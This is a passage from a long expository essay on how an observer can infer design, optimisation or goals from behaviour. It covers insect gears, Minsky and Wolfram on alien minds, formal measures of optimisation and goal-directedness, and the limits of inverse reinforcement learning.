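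Burrows and Sutton filmed the gears turning and then tested their function. When the researchers pulled the tendon of one leg's jumping muscle, the other leg moved with it, even in a dead insect. In some jumps, a few teeth slipped past before the gears engaged. Once a tooth caught, the second leg followed the first within a few millionths of a second. Each tooth has a curve at its base, which engineers also use to make gears less likely to shear. Burrows told Inside Science that the gears were "a convergence on a solution to the same problem".

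Natural selection produced the planthopper's gears and is itself an optimisation process, so meshing gears can still be evidence of some optimiser, though gears alone don't show that a mind designed them. An explorer might reasonably give more weight to the superconducting cables, since no known animal has them. But that judgement depends on experience of life on Earth, and until 2013 the same experience would have made working gears look like good evidence of a mind too.

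The insects also show how wrong one can be about a part's immediate purpose. Yudkowsky explained gears as distributing force from a central source, but each of the planthopper's hind legs has its own muscles, and the gears mainly keep the two legs in time. Horned beetles use gears differently again. In *Completely engaged three-dimensional mandibular gear-like structures in the adult horned beetles* (2019), Ichiishi, Shimada and colleagues found interlocking, gear-like surfaces on the jaws of all 22 horned beetle species they examined and on none of 16 other beetles. When they opened one jaw by hand, the other opened too. But the beetles often carve bark with one jaw at a time, so Ichiishi and colleagues think the main benefit is to share the load and keep a jaw from breaking. A visitor who concluded only that the gears transmit force would be right about all of these insects.

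Planthoppers lose their gears at the last moult. Adults rely on friction between the legs, yet they jump even faster than the young, at up to 5.5 metres per second. They may lose the gears because a broken tooth spoils the mechanism, and an insect can replace it only by moulting again. A visitor who had seen only the young might wrongly conclude that a jumping insect of this kind needs gears.

### Whether all problem-solvers think alike

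Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, extended this reasoning from devices to ideas in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985). He argued that people could talk with cooperative intelligent aliens because both would think in partly similar ways. Every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials. To use them well, it needs ways to represent objects, causes and goals, and to break hard problems into easier ones. He also proposed a "sparseness principle", which holds that some useful ideas have no close alternatives that are about as simple, so any search that begins with simple ideas will tend to find the same ones.

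Minsky's evidence came partly from an experiment with his student Daniel Bobrow on Turing machines, which are idealised computers that read and write symbols according to a fixed set of rules. They went through the first few thousand possible machines, starting with the smallest sets of rules. Some machines stopped, many erased their input, and most soon began repeating the same steps for ever. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by making a string of symbols one longer, over and over again. Minsky inferred that any different way of counting would need far more complicated rules, so a growing mind would come across ordinary counting first.

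Arithmetic does not allow small changes either. If someone decides that 139 and 145 are the same number, then 6 has to equal 0, and 4 plus 5 has to equal 3. Mathematicians use such systems, but a shepherd could not use one to keep track of sheep.

Minsky called his own arguments "very weak". He allowed that they might apply only to fairly early stages of a mind's development, when it still cares about survival and controlling its surroundings. Another problem is that the experiment ranks machines by the number of rules they need in one human notation, and an alien brain might search in a different order. Still, counting is so simple and useful that it is hard to imagine builders of spaceships without it.

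Even if Minsky is right that aliens would think like us, they may not want what we want. He expects them to have the concept of a goal, which leaves open what their goals are. People with opposed goals can reason in the same way, as a smuggler and a customs officer do when they use the same arithmetic.

### Purpose and mere computation

Stephen Wolfram, in *A New Kind of Science* (2002), also ran large numbers of very simple programs, but he came to a more pessimistic conclusion. He thinks people can describe any system either by its mechanism or by a purpose, and that they prefer purpose when that description is simpler, even for physical systems that settle into the state of lowest energy. A description in terms of purpose may fit well even if nobody made the system for that purpose, and from the system alone, he writes, "we will never ultimately be able to tell for sure" whether anyone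 did.

One can still guess whether an object was designed without knowing its purpose. Wolfram suggests that something made for a purpose should not do much that is irrelevant to it. His examples are cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and its neighbours'. Under rule 254, a cell turns black if it or either neighbour is black, so a single black cell grows into a solid triangle. Under rule 30, the pattern also spreads, but its interior is irregular. If the purpose was to make a pattern that expands evenly, rule 254 looks much more like something a person would have chosen.

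But Wolfram points out that rule 30 is good at generating sequences that look random, and people use it for this. For someone who wants random numbers, producing the jumble is the rule's purpose. His test therefore compares a system with purposes the observer already has in mind, and an observer who hasn't thought of the right purpose will see only clutter.

Another possible but unreliable clue is that the system is the simplest one that does a certain job. Wolfram searched exhaustively for the simplest automata that double the width of a pattern. An engineer might well choose one of these, but, as Wolfram notes, a similar search could also occur in nature without anyone intending it. A simple appearance is no more reliable as a clue. Human artefacts usually look simpler than natural objects, which Wolfram attributes to engineers' need to foresee what their machines will do. He expects more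 advanced technology to look less simple, even when its purpose is simple.

Wolfram would not accept arithmetic as a sign of a mind either. People have proposed prime numbers as a signal that any intelligent species would recognise, but he replies that many simple systems can generate primes without intelligence, and that very little human technology depends on them. This conflicts less than it seems to with Minsky's claim that minds will discover arithmetic, because Wolfram is denying the converse, that whatever produces arithmetic has a mind. Minsky's own experiment supports Wolfram, since if counting turns up among the first few thousand sets of rules, it takes very little to produce it.

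Wolfram and Minsky disagree more seriously about what to call intelligent. In the Wolfram Institute's 2022 essay *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology*, Wolfram imagines a spacecraft that sends probes into a swirling storm on another planet. The storm changes in response, the spacecraft reacts, and something like a conversation follows. According to his "principle of computational equivalence", almost any system whose behaviour is not obviously simple carries out computations as sophisticated as those of a human brain. He therefore counts the weather as an alien intelligence, though he sees no obvious way to attribute purposes to it. Minsky, who had also considered storms and streams, thought it made no sense to call them intelligent unless someone could say how they resembled other intelligent things, and they did not appear to solve hard problems.

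For anyone interested in aims, Minsky has the stronger argument. Even if a storm's computations are as complicated as a brain's, Wolfram's principle gives no reason to think that the storm is an optimiser. Wolfram is right that one can never be sure, but requiring certainty would rule out even Paley's watch. The explorer with the superconducting cables only has to judge which explanation makes the cables more probable.

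His point about familiar purposes is harder to answer, and it affects real searches for alien technology. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested looking for the waste heat of huge structures built around stars to capture their light. The search relies on instrumental convergence, since it assumes that an advanced civilisation would want a great deal of energy, without assuming what the energy would be for. In 2024 a project called Hephaistos picked out seven candidates from about five million stars. Other astronomers soon found radio sources close to three of them, suggesting that the heat came from dusty galaxies far behind the stars. If one of the remaining candidates turned out to be artificial, its heat would show roughly how much energy the builders collected, but not what they used it for.

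Archaeologists have the same trouble with objects that humans made. Some large prehistoric structures line up with the sun or stars, but Wolfram says it is almost never clear whether their builders intended this. The Antikythera device, from around 100 BC, is a box of bronze gears found in a shipwreck off a Greek island. The gears leave no doubt that someone built it, but working out its purpose was very difficult and depended on tracing a long tradition of astronomical clocks and mechanical models of the planets.

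## Measuring optimisation and testing for a target

People infer that somebody made the Antikythera device from their experience with human machines, and this kind of inference might fail with something less familiar. Several researchers have looked for a calculation to replace it. The calculation would use a record of outcomes or behaviour to measure how strongly something optimises, or to test whether it makes sense to say that it has a goal at all.

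### Optimisation in bits

The simplest measure comes from Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). List the outcomes that could have happened, rank them from best to worst, and find what share of them are at least as good as the one that did happen. If $X$ is the set of possible outcomes and $x^*$ is the one reached, then

$$\text{optimisation power} = -\log_2 \frac{\text{number of outcomes in } X \text{ at least as good as } x^*}{\text{number of outcomes in } X}$$

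An outcome that only one possibility in 1,024 can match scores 10 bits, and one in a million is about 20 bits.

Suppose a panel has ten lights, each on or off, and more lights are better. Only one of the 1,024 possible arrangements has all ten on, so it scores 10 bits. Eleven arrangements have at least nine lights on, so nine lights score about 6.5 bits. Five lights, a typical result if coin tosses set the lights, score about 0.7 bits. An outcome can score highly without being the best possible. In *Optimization* (2008), Yudkowsky points out that a Toyota Corolla could be faster and safer, but that almost every other arrangement of its atoms would not be a car.

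The score depends on the ranking and on how one counts the possibilities. If a single switch controls all ten lights, there are only two possible outcomes, and having them all on scores one bit instead of ten. The score therefore means little unless the observer knows what would happen without an optimiser.

Readers of the two essays also objected that the measure ignores how many attempts a process makes, so a program that tries every possibility in turn would get the highest score. Yudkowsky answers that intelligence is a different quantity, optimisation power divided by the resources used. This is why he calls evolution stupid even though its products score highly.

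Another reader objected to treating a high score as evidence of an optimiser. Suppose that any optimiser in the area would have achieved at least 100 bits. An outcome of 10 bits is then evidence against an optimiser, even though chance alone would do so well only once in 1,024 times. Sober's point about design applies here too. One has to compare how probable the outcome is under each explanation, and the measure gives only its probability under chance.

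### A target for every outcome

A more basic problem is that the formula works with any ranking. If the ten lights end up in a meaningless pattern, someone can rank that pattern first, and it will score 10 bits. In the same way, a landslide would count as an extremely powerful optimiser if someone ranked the exact arrangement of stones it left behind first.

Altair (2023), in *Draft: Detecting optimization*, answers this by comparing it with an old puzzle about coins. Someone who sees a coin land heads twenty times in a row will conclude that it isn't fair. The puzzle is why this sequence should be suspicious, when a fair coin is just as likely to give twenty heads as any other particular sequence of twenty flips.

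The reason is that another explanation makes it far more probable. A coin that always lands heads gives twenty heads with certainty, while a fair coin does so once in $2^{20}$ attempts, or about once in a million. Suppose that before the first toss the odds were only 1 to 10,000 that the coin always lands heads. Afterwards they are

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times 2^{20} \approx 105$$

to one in favour.

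Now suppose that the coin gives a jumble of heads and tails. A hidden mechanism for producing exactly that jumble would also make the result certain, but there are $2^{20}$ possible sequences and no reason to single out this one in advance. If the 1 in 10,000 is divided equally among all such mechanisms, each gets only $1/2^{20}$ of it. Multiplying by $2^{20}$ then gives 1 in 10,000 again, so the twenty tosses provide no evidence of rigging.

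"Always heads" gets more than an equal share of the weight because it is simple. Altair suggests making this exact by giving more weight to explanations that a shorter computer program can express. This also catches patterns that people would miss. The binary digits of π look random, but a short program produces them, so this method would soon detect a coin that followed them. No short program expresses the claim that the landslide was aiming at exactly this heap, because the program would have to specify the position of every stone.

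Altair also gives a reason to expect real targets to be simple. If an optimiser contains a description of its target, that description must be much shorter than a full description of the world the optimiser acts on, because it has to fit inside the optimiser. This seems right for people and robots, but it doesn't apply to natural selection, which contains no description of a target.

The method is limited because no program can find the shortest program in every case, and because the shortest program's length depends somewhat on the programming language. Simplicity alone also doesn't show that anything was aiming at a result. A salt crystal, for example, is very regular, and ordinary chemistry explains its regularity.

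### Whether a goal shortens the description

Yudkowsky's rule for deciding when to speak of goals deals with the crystal too. Imagine sending someone a message that describes everything a system did. One may begin by stating a goal, which takes up space, and then leave out whatever the goal allows the receiver to work out. Stating the goal is worthwhile only if

$$L(\text{goal}) + L(\text{behaviour given the goal}) < L(\text{behaviour under the best rival description})$$

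where $L$ is length in bits.

For example, suppose a robot vacuum cleaner makes 30 moves each evening to get back to its charger, each in one of four directions. Listing the moves takes 60 bits an evening. Suppose that saying the robot follows the shortest route to its charger takes 200 bits, and that a receiver who knows where the furniture is can predict every move from this. After four evenings, the list of moves is 240 bits long, while the description of the goal is still 200.

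But if the furniture never moves, it is simpler to list the route once and add "the same every evening". Mentioning the goal is useful only when someone keeps rearranging the room, because then yesterday's route no longer works. Yudkowsky makes the same point more generally, saying that talk of goals is more useful than a mechanical description when we can disturb a system enough to lose track of its intermediate steps and still predict where it will end up. Someone playing against the chess computer Deep Blue could predict its victory much more easily than its moves. But if a coin always lands heads, saying that it *wants* to adds nothing.

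When the goal is unknown, the observer has to use some of the evidence to find it. The first few evenings might suggest that the robot is heading for the charger, but only its later behaviour can confirm this. An observer who keeps changing the proposed goal to fit each new evening never gains any evidence for it, because every evening was used to choose the goal.

### Returning to a target after a disturbance

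Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, makes recovery from disturbance central to his definition of optimisation. One of his examples is a program that calculates the square root of two. It starts with a guess, such as 1, and repeatedly changes it slightly in whichever direction brings its square closer to 2. If someone replaces the current guess with 3 halfway through, the program still arrives at 1.41421. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if someone changed a value like this while they were running.

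Flint calls something an optimising system if it tends to move from any of a large set of states, its "basin of attraction", into a much smaller set of target states, even when disturbed. Builders at work on a house qualify, since they will replace a wall that someone removes overnight. Billiard balls do not, because nudging one changes where they all come to rest. A satellite doesn't qualify either, because it stays in its new orbit after a push. The universe as a whole is moving towards maximum disorder, but it doesn't qualify because nearly all its possible states are close to maximum disorder, so the target set is not small.

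These are nearly Nagel's plasticity and persistence, and his marble in a bowl meets them. Flint accepts this and treats optimisation as a matter of degree. A ball rolling into a valley will stop at a barrier, but a robot programmed to get the ball to the bottom can lift it over. The robot also adds new weaknesses, because a tiny change to its memory could disable it or make it push the ball to the top instead. Flint suggests that the second kind of change, which gives the system a different target but keeps it robust, may point to something like an agent. No tiny change to a valley without a robot would redirect the ball to the top.

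His definition was partly a response to a problem Daniel Filan raised in *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*. Filan objected to the idea that a thing optimises for a goal if the goal is better achieved than it would be if that thing were missing or scrambled. By that test, a bottle cap would be an optimiser, since without it the water would spill. A person's liver would be optimising for their bank balance, because without a liver they could not earn money.

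Flint's definition excludes the bottle cap. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so it doesn't move into a smaller set of states, and the cap doesn't bring back any that escapes. Flint says the question about the liver has no answer. A person earning money is part of an optimising system, but asking which organ does the optimising is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

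The "missing or scrambled" test also fails in the other direction, as Filan noted in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. Suppose a robot tidies a room while a second robot waits to take over if the first breaks down. The room would end up just as tidy without the first robot, so the test doesn't count it as an optimiser, even though it does the tidying.

Filan concludes that whether a system is an agent depends on how it works internally. Evan Hubinger and colleagues proposed a definition of this kind in 2019, which *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes referred to as "optimisers"* adopts. The definition requires a system to search internally through options for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Neither bottle caps nor natural selection meets it. The definition is hard to apply to an unfamiliar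 system, because an observer has to look inside and recognise an objective there.

### Agent or device

The other tests start from Dennett's idea that treating something as an agent is justified when it helps to predict its behaviour. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turn this into a probability that a system is an agent rather than a device. They describe a device by a rule for responding to its inputs, and an agent by the goal it pursues. A falling stone is easier to predict as a device, while the network that chooses moves in the Go program AlphaGo is easier to predict as an agent, because "it wants to win" is a much shorter description than the list of the network's internal numbers. A thermostat is a borderline case because both descriptions are about equally simple.

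The method takes a record of what the system observed and did, an account of its surroundings, a set of possible rules and a set of possible goals. Let $M_d$ be the average probability that the devices would have behaved as the system did, and $M_g$ the same average for the agents, which may sometimes make mistakes. If both kinds were equally likely at the start, then

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{record}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

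Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. They modelled an agent as trying to reach one of the balloons, and a device as following a rule that set its next move from its last move and whatever was in front of it. There are about 280 trillion such rules. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to one that it was an agent. When it ran in circles, the method classified it as a device. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because the route was hard to find by accident.

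Whether the observer infers an agent or a device can depend heavily on which hypotheses are allowed. In one test, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned towards another. If agents had to keep one goal, the result favoured a device by about a trillion to one. Once Orseau and colleagues let agents occasionally change goals, it favoured an agent by about 700 trillion to one.

The method can only choose between its two descriptions, even when both predict poorly. After 100 random moves, it gave a probability of 0.92 that the triangle was a device, although both descriptions had predicted the moves slightly worse than giving each direction a one in four chance every time. By the message-length rule, the observer should have rejected both.

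Even with every computable rule and goal on the list, agents would be hard to distinguish from devices. A device can contain a general program for working out the best way to reach any goal, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of that program to the description. With a long enough record, the extra length makes little difference, and an observer with unlimited computing power could hardly tell agents and devices apart. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising devices for computing time. That penalty doesn't count the time agents spend planning, so agents need a penalty too, and somebody has to decide how large it should be. Orseau and colleagues present the result as a subjective probability, relative to the observer.

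### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how goal-directed a system is instead of sorting systems into two categories. Their running example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at one end or the other. The mouse can see where the cheese is, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. They ask how goal-directed this mouse is.

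To find out, they compare its policy with what one would expect of something that was pursuing cheese with more or less skill. For each level of success, they take the most random policy that achieves it, so as to assume as little as possible beyond the goal. In this simple case, the predicted probability of action $d$ in situation $s$ is proportional to $e^{\beta R(d,s)}$, where $R$ is the expected reward. A larger $\beta$ means a more reliable pursuer of reward, and $\beta = 0$ means random choice. They choose the predictor that fits best and ask how much better it does than guessing:

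$$\mathrm{MEG}_R(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi} \left[ \sum_t \left( \log \pi'(d_t \mid s_t) - \log \frac{1}{n} \right) \right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the actual policy, $\pi'$ ranges over the predicted policies, $n$ is the number of available actions, and the sum covers all decisions. MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness.

The best predictor gives an 80 per cent probability to the mouse going towards the cheese, matching how often it does so. The average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's choice is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that moved at random would score zero, and one that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, or one bit, which is the maximum for a single choice between two options. Multiplying all the rewards by ten does not change the score, because the best $\beta$ shrinks by the same factor. A mouse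 that always ran *away* from the cheese would also score 0.69, because the measure does not distinguish pursuit from avoidance.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a small grid where the reward was in one corner, next to a cliff. As they replaced more of a policy's moves with random ones, its score fell towards zero. They then enlarged the rewarded area from one square along each edge to four. The score for the true reward fell, although each policy was still the best possible, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying. When they instead used a learning program to find the reward function that best explained the moves, the score stayed high. This was because the policies went to the nearest rewarded squares, so a narrower goal that valued only those squares predicted their moves better than the true reward did.

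So the best-fitting goal need not be the one that the behaviour was designed to serve. The paper also proves that if a policy can affect a later result only through an earlier one, its score for the earlier result is at least as high as for the later one. Someone working towards a result next week, for example, must score at least as high for the state of things tomorrow. This lets researchers detect goals without waiting for the later result, but it also means that a high score doesn't distinguish a final goal from an instrumental one.

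A bad choice of variables also brings back the arbitrary-target problem. Any policy that never varies gets the maximum score for the goal of taking exactly the actions it takes. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goals over the effects of actions instead of the actions, and they note that scoring a language model on its own text would therefore reveal little. The score may be misleadingly low if the system's goal involves something that nobody measured. Recorded behaviour is also not enough for the calculation, because researchers need to try other policies in the same environment.

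### Optimal for something

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) work out exactly how bad the arbitrary-target problem can get. They assume complete knowledge of how a system would respond to any sequence of inputs, then look for an imagined environment, with a signal for success, in which those responses give the best possible chance of succeeding at least once. Each such environment represents a combination of beliefs and goal that one could consistently attribute to the system. It need not resemble the system's actual environment.

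They prove that a system's behaviour is the *only* best policy for some such environment exactly when the behaviour is deterministic, meaning it involves no chance. For a traffic light that changes every 60 seconds, we can imagine a world in which a single early or late change would rule out success for ever. In that world, only the light's actual behaviour could succeed. The same argument works for any deterministic system, which proves one half of the result.

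The framework also shows how closely the beliefs we attribute to an agent depend on the goals we attribute to it. Suppose an agent's first action has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding, which takes it to room X. If the action fails, the agent goes to room Y. It can't tell the rooms apart. In X it must press a red button to succeed again, and in Y it must press a blue one to succeed for the first time. If it wants to succeed at least once, it should press blue, because the choice matters only if the first action failed. It therefore acts as if it were sure of being in Y, although it has a 90 per cent chance of being in X.

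McGregor and colleagues call their theorem a kind of "no-go" result for attempts to recognise agents by their behaviour. In the more technical companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), they say it calls into question whether one can separate agents from non-agents in the way *Agents and Devices* assumes. The theorem rules out any test that counts all goals equally. But Orseau and colleagues don't do that. They either limit the goals to a short list, such as four balloons, or give complicated goals less weight.

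The traffic light's imagined world has the same problem as the rigged coin. Describing it requires stating everything the light does and then adding that anything else would be fatal, which takes longer than describing the light alone. The attribution therefore fails under the message-length rule. McGregor and colleagues accept that such attributions are rarely useful, and that their framework does not yet provide a way to tell which ones are better. They suspect that the answer depends on limits on memory and computation, which real agents have and their ideal ones mostly lack.

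Knowing how a system works inside would narrow the choice. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, ask whether a machine's internal states can be read as beliefs that change correctly with new evidence, and its outputs as the best actions given those beliefs. The beliefs must be consistent but may be false, so an animal with a wrong picture of its surroundings could still pass. But the method needs a full account of the machine's workings, and it requires beliefs to change without any approximation, which hardly any living creature's would.

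### Can anyone measure goal-directedness objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. Some of their examples involve a mouse that cannot affect the outcome. If the box contains no cheese, every route is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse looking for cheese may look the same as one wandering about. If the mouse will fall into a black hole whichever way it goes, moving at random is an optimal way to reach the black hole.

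These cases don't seriously undermine the 2024 measure, which gives a score of zero when nothing the mouse does can affect the reward. That score is sensible, because a mouse's movements in an empty box provide no evidence about whether it likes cheese. MacDermott and colleagues say that a lack of evidence doesn't necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness.

It is harder to decide how specifically to describe the goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese or any food, or it may want to keep the cheese from another mouse. One can always add another condition to get a different goal that fits the same behaviour. Experimenters can distinguish some of these goals by replacing the cheese with bread, just as replacing flies with pellets distinguishes two descriptions of what a frog snaps at. They can't distinguish all of them, because every experiment leaves some distinctions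 untested.

Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that the 2024 measure was built for one agent in an environment that doesn't respond strategically. If two mice are after the same cheese, each may be guessing what the other will do, so a mouse that runs the wrong way could be bluffing or could have a poor sense of smell. Models that cover such cases exist, but the calculations soon become too large to carry out.

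In their own experiment, they trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They conclude that very different internals can serve the same goal. But the networks only classified data points and did not act on anything, so the result is weak evidence about systems that plan.

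Their main conclusion is that a score describes the fit between a system and somebody's model of it, not the system alone. The best reply is to accept this but deny that it makes the score arbitrary. A passenger's speed also depends on whether it is measured relative to the train or the ground, but nobody can choose what the speedometer reads. Likewise, observers who agree on the environment, the possible goals and what to measure will get the same score for the same behaviour. They can also find out that they chose badly, since someone who says that the triangle wants the green balloon will make poor predictions when it keeps going to the magenta one.

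Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the measures as practical tools, provided researchers state their assumptions. They would prefer to watch how systems behave in realistic simulations, without trying to define the systems' goals first. That may well be a better way to find out whether a system is dangerous. But whoever watches the simulation still has to choose what to measure, because they must decide which patterns count as persistence or interference.

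### Two of the measures applied to natural selection

In a prisoner's dilemma, the number of bits that natural selection scores depends on how one ranks the possible outcomes. Suppose there are 100 individuals, each of which could be a cooperator or a defector, and selection leaves only defectors. If one ranks the $2^{100}$ possible populations by number of defectors, only the actual outcome is at the top, so selection scores 100 bits. Ranking them by average fitness puts the actual outcome at the bottom, and selection scores zero because every possible population is at least as good.

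Both numbers are correct, and they describe the same event. Anyone who knew the payoffs could have chosen the ranking by defectors beforehand, so it isn't a cheat like the rigged coin. But it may still fail the message-length rule. The formula for changing frequencies already predicts every generation from the payoffs and the starting mixture, so saying that selection was aiming at defection adds nothing. Describing selection as having a target is more useful when nobody can list the mutations in advance, as with insects that become resistant to a poison in different ways.

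The score also doesn't show how a process got its result. The essay *Optimisation: Selective versus Predictive* distinguishes behaviour guided towards an outcome by predictions from behaviour selected for producing that outcome. Resistant insects could score the same number of bits whether selection or a geneticist produced them.

Flint's definition can be applied to each population together with its surroundings. In the sickle-cell example, selection takes the allele to 11 per cent whether it starts at 1 per cent or 60, and brings it back if migrants push it away. The population and the malaria together are therefore an optimising system. If the malaria disappears, the target changes and the allele becomes rare. The definition does not require the target to be good for anyone. A population playing the prisoner's dilemma also qualifies, because any mixture that includes some defectors ends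 up almost entirely defectors.

It also distinguishes selection from what selection has produced. Flint considers a tree, which grows towards its full size and will often sprout again if someone cuts it down. Natural selection may explain why such trees exist, but it doesn't drive an individual tree to grow back. A population of trees under selection can also have a target that no single tree is growing towards.

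Rock-paper-scissors fails both tests. Yudkowsky says that when one allele beats a second, the second beats a third and the third beats the first, one can't interpret the changes as optimisation, because no consistent ranking puts each new state above the last. In the continuous version of the game, the population follows a fixed cycle. If a disturbance changes the mixture, the population follows a different cycle and never returns to the old one, like Flint's satellite after a push.

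## Why behaviour alone does not settle what an agent wants

Even if one of these tests has convinced an observer that a creature is an agent, and the observer has a complete record of what it does, inferring its goals from its choices requires an assumption about how wants lead to actions. People make such inferences about one another all the time, and economists do the same when they infer what shoppers value from what they buy. People seldom notice the assumption because they share it.

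### Inverse reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learning program learns to act in ways that collect more numerical reward. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described the reverse problem, inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches an expert and looks for a reward function that would explain what the expert does. A reward function states how good each state or action is for the agent, and is often much shorter than a list of what to do in every situation. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes their two reasons for studying this problem, which were to model how humans and animals learn and to build machines that could learn to behave well in a particular domain.

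The program also needs a rule that connects rewards with behaviour. The simplest is that the expert always acts optimally. A common alternative, of the kind MacDermott and colleagues used to predict their mouse, makes the probability of an action proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$. Here $Q$ is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then acts as well as possible, and a larger $\beta$ again means fewer mistakes. Researchers call an agent that follows this rule Boltzmann-rational.

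If $\beta$ is 1 and someone chooses tea over coffee 73 per cent of the time, tea must be worth one unit more to them than coffee. Their mistakes can be informative if the observer knows how they make them, whereas a perfectly rational person would choose tea every time and reveal only that they preferred it. But if $\beta$ were 2, meaning that the person chose more carefully, the same choices would imply a difference of only half a unit, so an observer who doesn't know $\beta$ can't tell from the choices alone how strong the preference is.

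### The chess player who always loses

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer without knowing the rule. They call the rule a planner. It turns a reward function into a policy, which gives the agent's action in every situation, and it includes all the agent's errors and biases. If $p$ is the planner, $R$ the reward function and $\pi$ the policy, then

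$$p(R) = \pi$$

The observer can see at most $\pi$ and has to infer both $p$ and $R$ from it. This is like knowing that two numbers add up to ten and having to say what they are.

Suppose a woman loses every game of chess she plays. For simplicity, each game comes down to a last choice between a winning move and a losing move, and she always makes the losing one. At least three explanations fit her behaviour.

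| What she wants | Reward for winning | Reward for losing | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| To win | 1 | −1 | Picks the move with the lowest reward |
| To lose | −1 | 1 | Picks the move with the highest reward |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | Makes the losing move whatever the rewards are |

Always picking the lowest reward is an extreme way of playing badly, but a planner with more ordinary weaknesses could make the same moves. Watching more games will not show which of the three accounts is right, because they all predict that the player will keep losing.

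Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward function into that policy. One such planner ignores its reward function and always produces the policy. Even knowing exactly how someone would act in every situation therefore does not rule out any reward function.

The difference between the accounts still matters to anyone who wants to help her. Suppose a helper can make the last move for her. If the helper wins the game and she wanted to lose, she gets −1 instead of 1, a shortfall of 2. If the helper tosses a coin, the expected shortfall is 1 whichever result she wanted. The helper cannot guarantee an expected shortfall below 1, which is half the worst possible. Armstrong and Mindermann take a general version of this bound from earlier work on faulty reward signals.

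Seeing how an agent responds to interference does not by itself show what it wants. Armstrong, in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, imagines an agent that keeps pressing one button until somebody flips a switch, then keeps pressing another until somebody flips it back. The agent may want to press the first button, and the switch overrides its will, as brain surgery might. It may want to press the second, and the switch frees it from something like a tiresome social duty. Or the switch may change what it enjoys. An observer who knows everything the agent will ever do still cannot tell which explanation is right. A device this simple may have no preferences, but people can also change their behaviour under pressure, and an observer has to decide which behaviour reflects what they want.

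### Why the simplest account need not be right

When several theories fit their data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Choosing the simplest theory resolved the cases of the rigged coin and the arbitrary target, and Armstrong at first thought it might work here too. He and Mindermann measured the complexity $K$ of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both.

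Take any pair that fits the behaviour, including the true one. A short program can apply the planner to the reward function to get the policy. Another short program can turn the policy into a planner that ignores rewards, and add a reward function that is zero everywhere. Write $p_\pi$ for that planner and $c$ for the combined length of the two conversion programs. Then

$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(p, R) + c$$

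for every pair $(p, R)$ that fits. The number $c$ does not depend on how complicated the agent is. A full description of a person's behaviour might take millions of bits and the conversions only a few hundred, so "she wants nothing and follows a fixed rule" will always be almost as simple as the best account available, if not the simplest.

A similar construction describes the agent as perfectly rational and wanting only to do exactly what it does. Another takes any account that fits the behaviour and reverses both the planner and the rewards. The reversal takes only two minus signs, so "she wants to win and picks the worst move for winning" is about as simple as "she wants to lose and picks the best move for losing".

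So a preference for simplicity cannot rule out the absurd accounts. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it would also count against the sensible account, which has to include where each action departs from what the person wants. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account has to include how much of each price was a mistake. People disagree about such judgements and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them, so the account also contains information about whoever drew it up.

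This part of the argument is a conjecture, because nobody has defined a "sensible" account precisely enough to prove anything about its length. Even if the conjecture is wrong, we can't use simplicity to tell the sensible account from its reversal.

The result also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true account has the shortest code, but they would have to know the true account first. In his introduction to Armstrong's essay, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah cautions that the proof concerns program length and does not clearly extend to every way of penalising complexity, though he thinks it suggests that other ways would fail too. Counting running time as well as length does not help, because an agent that wants nothing can run its fixed rule as fast as any other agent can produce the same behaviour.

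This is consistent with the rule that talk of goals is useful when it shortens a description. The shortest program that reproduces a strong chess player's moves probably includes a search for winning positions. But the account on which she wants nothing can place that whole search inside the planner. A short description can therefore reveal the search without settling whether she wants to win.

Two accounts of what an agent wants that yield the same policy always predict the same behaviour, so watching the agent cannot show which is wrong, even though they differ about what would be good for it. By contrast, two theories about planets that fit the same observations may eventually make different predictions, which astronomers can test.

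### What stays uncertain when the planner is known

If the observer knows the planner, the remaining uncertainty is much milder. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly how much an observer with unlimited data could learn. For a Boltzmann-rational agent with a known $\beta$, two kinds of change to the reward function do not change its behaviour.

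One is "potential shaping". It gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ to

$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

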